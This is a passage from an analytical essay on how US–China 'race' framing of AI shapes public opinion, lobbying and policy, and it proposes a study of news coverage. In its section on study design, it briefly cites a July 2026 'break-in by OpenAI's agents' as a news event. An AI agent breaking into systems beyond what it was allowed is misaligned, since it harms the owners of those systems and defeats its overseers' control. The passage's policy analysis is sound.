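The competition has a clearer influence on what people want to do. In the Politico poll, Americans were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the danger, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize the lead. So some people who think AI might destroy humanity would still not risk losing the lead to prevent it. The third meaning of crowding out would produce this pattern, but the poll can't show whether news coverage caused it.

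The answer depends on what voters are asked to trade the lead for. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. "Stricter rules" sounds less drastic than "slow down", and voters may doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead. A newspaper could truthfully report from the two polls either that Americans would give up the lead for safety or that they are divided about it.

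In a 47-country KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, 69 percent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent in the United States. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

The same study included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented policies with randomly varied features so that researchers can measure how much each feature matters. On average across the seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. It is therefore not obvious that the public in either the US or China would oppose an agreement between the two governments.

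### From opinion to policy

Race framing could affect policy without changing many minds, because lobbyists and legislators can act on it before public opinion shifts. California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing of powerful AI models before release. In 2024, its opponents ran a website, funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Lawfare reports that supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws used a similar argument in advertisements.

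*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that arms-race framing has encouraged the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. It quotes a 2025 Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". When both parties accept that the United States must beat China, a proposal for safety rules has to address that competition.

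It is hard to say how many rules the China argument has stopped, because companies opposed regulation before they had it. Transformer notes that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when the subject was privacy and facial recognition. Without the China argument, lobbyists would probably have talked about jobs or small businesses, and might have won anyway.

Race framing also doesn't always favour less regulation. The Biden administration used the race to justify strict controls on chips, while the Trump administration used it to justify removing rules and selling American technology abroad. The framing alone therefore can't determine policy. But both administrations judged AI policies largely by their effect on China's position, which left little reason to consider measures that would protect both countries equally.

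The race framing may affect debate in China too. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended meetings in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening, which describes a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is plausible, because an official in Beijing who proposes a limit has to explain why the Americans won't exploit it.

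### Is race rhetoric itself dangerous?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. In a race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, and governments are more likely to come into conflict. Talk of a race can produce the same behaviour if people believe it. The paper also looks for alternatives to the race framing that would encourage collaboration.

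In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world started as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race would require both sides to be trying to win, he argues, and the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. He adds that many of the people who promote the story benefit from it through investments or weaker rules.

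*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. If American officials announce that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, Chinese officials who had been thinking mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals must consider what happens if the Americans are right. They might then start their own programme, which American officials would take as proof that they had been right.

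Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, similarly writes that race language has become a defining feature of how China and the United States talk to each other, and that it risks deepening their mistrust when they most need to cooperate.

Three of these critiques are closely connected and should not count as independent assessments of China's intentions. The Transformer article's author is working on a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its statement about who promotes the narrative. The claim about intentions may also soon be out of date, since Chinese policy can change faster than the literature on it.

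The opposing case is that the United States needs a lead in AI and that describing the competition honestly helps it keep one. Dario Amodei argued for the first claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that American companies would have the chips. If Chinese companies got them too, he wrote, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take the lead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If export controls kept the chips from China, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies holding such systems.

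The essay's stated aim is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. It doesn't discuss AI escaping human control or say that a lead would allow more time for safety. Amodei connected the two in the September 2026 essay, where he proposed that democracies slow down as much as they could without losing their lead.

The argument is that safety work takes time, which a developer with a rival close behind doesn't have. An American laboratory with a six-month lead can spend four months testing a model and still release it first, but with a two-month lead the same tests would put it behind. Someone who believes this could support both chip controls and a slowdown without contradiction.

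One difficulty is that the American lead is short. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and in September 2026 Hu Xijin put the gap at three to six months. These are rough estimates by people with opposite sympathies, but they suggest that the lead leaves a few months for safety and that efforts to widen it have so far not stopped it from shrinking.

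A larger difficulty comes from Amodei's own suggestion in the essay that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems will help build smarter ones. If that is true, a country would gain far more from using its lead to build the next system than from using it to test the last one, so the leader would have a strong reason not to use the extra time to be careful.

Critics of race rhetoric dispute that such a lasting victory is possible. Lawfare argues that the metaphor implies a finish line that doesn't exist, and that knowledge about AI spreads because competitors quickly copy and distil it. The American accusations of distillation support this point. Neither country gains much by racing if its lead won't last, though the country behind would have reason to fear a rival that built superintelligence first and could keep its advantage.

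That fear is itself a danger. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. Its organisers worry that a state that is behind could launch a risky attack if it sees its rival is about to deploy a decisive system. A large lead might therefore provide time for safety work but also make war more likely.

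Much of the disagreement depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing for superintelligence, American laboratories could slow down with little strategic disadvantage, and Amodei's condition would be fairly easy to meet. But avoiding the word "race" wouldn't stop China if it would rush ahead. Reporters could help readers judge this by asking what Chinese laboratories are spending and building, which is more informative than another ranking of models.

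### Can race stories raise concern about catastrophe?

Readers of a story about a race to superintelligence learn, at least, that serious people expect superintelligence. They may also read about weapons, cyberattacks or a world under one country's control. Some will conclude that their side must win, and others that nobody should be building superintelligence. Zhu found that one issue can draw attention to another, so the second reaction is worth looking for.

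There is some evidence that race framing can draw attention to shared risk. In the 2019 experiment, the arms-race article made Americans less keen on military AI by describing where the race might lead. The organisers of Intelligence Rising say that running the games made them significantly more concerned about the consequences of a race, particularly a direct military conflict. They also observed that people playing the Chinese government tended to put aligned AI first, and took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. These are the impressions of organisers who presumably already thought the subject important, and the players' choices don't show how the Chinese government would act.

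News stories that frame AI development as a race bring to mind war with an enemy more naturally than loss of control over AI, which can happen without one. Race coverage could therefore make readers more frightened without leading them to see AI as a danger that both countries share.

### A study that could settle it

A better test would collect many AI stories in Chinese and English, from similar kinds of outlet, and compare coverage before and after sudden events. Coverage of planned events begins to change beforehand, because editors prepare for summits and officials choose when to announce chip rules. The fall in Nvidia's share price on 27 January 2025 would be suitable because no editor had planned for it. July 2026 would be much harder to use. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the 16th, and within a week Chinese outlets were covering the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so either event could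 have caused a change in shared-risk stories.

Researchers would also need a comparison topic, because coverage can change for reasons unrelated to a release. Suppose shared-risk stories fall from 12 to 8 in the month after a Chinese AI release, while stories about pandemic risk, which the release shouldn't affect, fall from 12 to 11. The estimated effect of the release is then a loss of three stories, not four. For each story, coders would record whether it mentions a catastrophe that threatens both countries, what the story recommends, and whether that recommendation depends on the rival.

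The competing explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | After a rival's surprise release | After a serious AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Race stories take space from shared-risk stories | Fewer shared-risk stories | Fewer race stories |
| AI coverage grows at the expense of other subjects | As many shared-risk stories, but a smaller share | As many race stories, but a smaller share |
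| Race stories draw attention to danger | More shared-risk stories | No clear prediction |
| Journalists follow officials | Little change until officials raise the danger | Little change until officials respond |
| The race decides the conclusion | More stories that mention danger and recommend winning | Stories about the accident that end with China, or with America |

The sample would have to be large because shared-risk stories are probably rare. If they make up 4 percent of AI coverage, researchers would need about 1,140 independent stories from each period, in each language, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 2 percent. Even a study this large would detect only quick displacement of shared-risk stories, and could miss a habit that editors had formed over ten years.

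Measuring the effects on readers would require a separate experiment, run the same way in both countries. Researchers would give people a race story, a shared-risk story, both or neither, and then ask how worried they were about catastrophe and whether they would accept limits on their own country's laboratories. If people who read both stories were as worried as those who read only the shared-risk story, but less willing to accept limits, the race story would have changed what people wanted to do about the risk without making them less worried about it.
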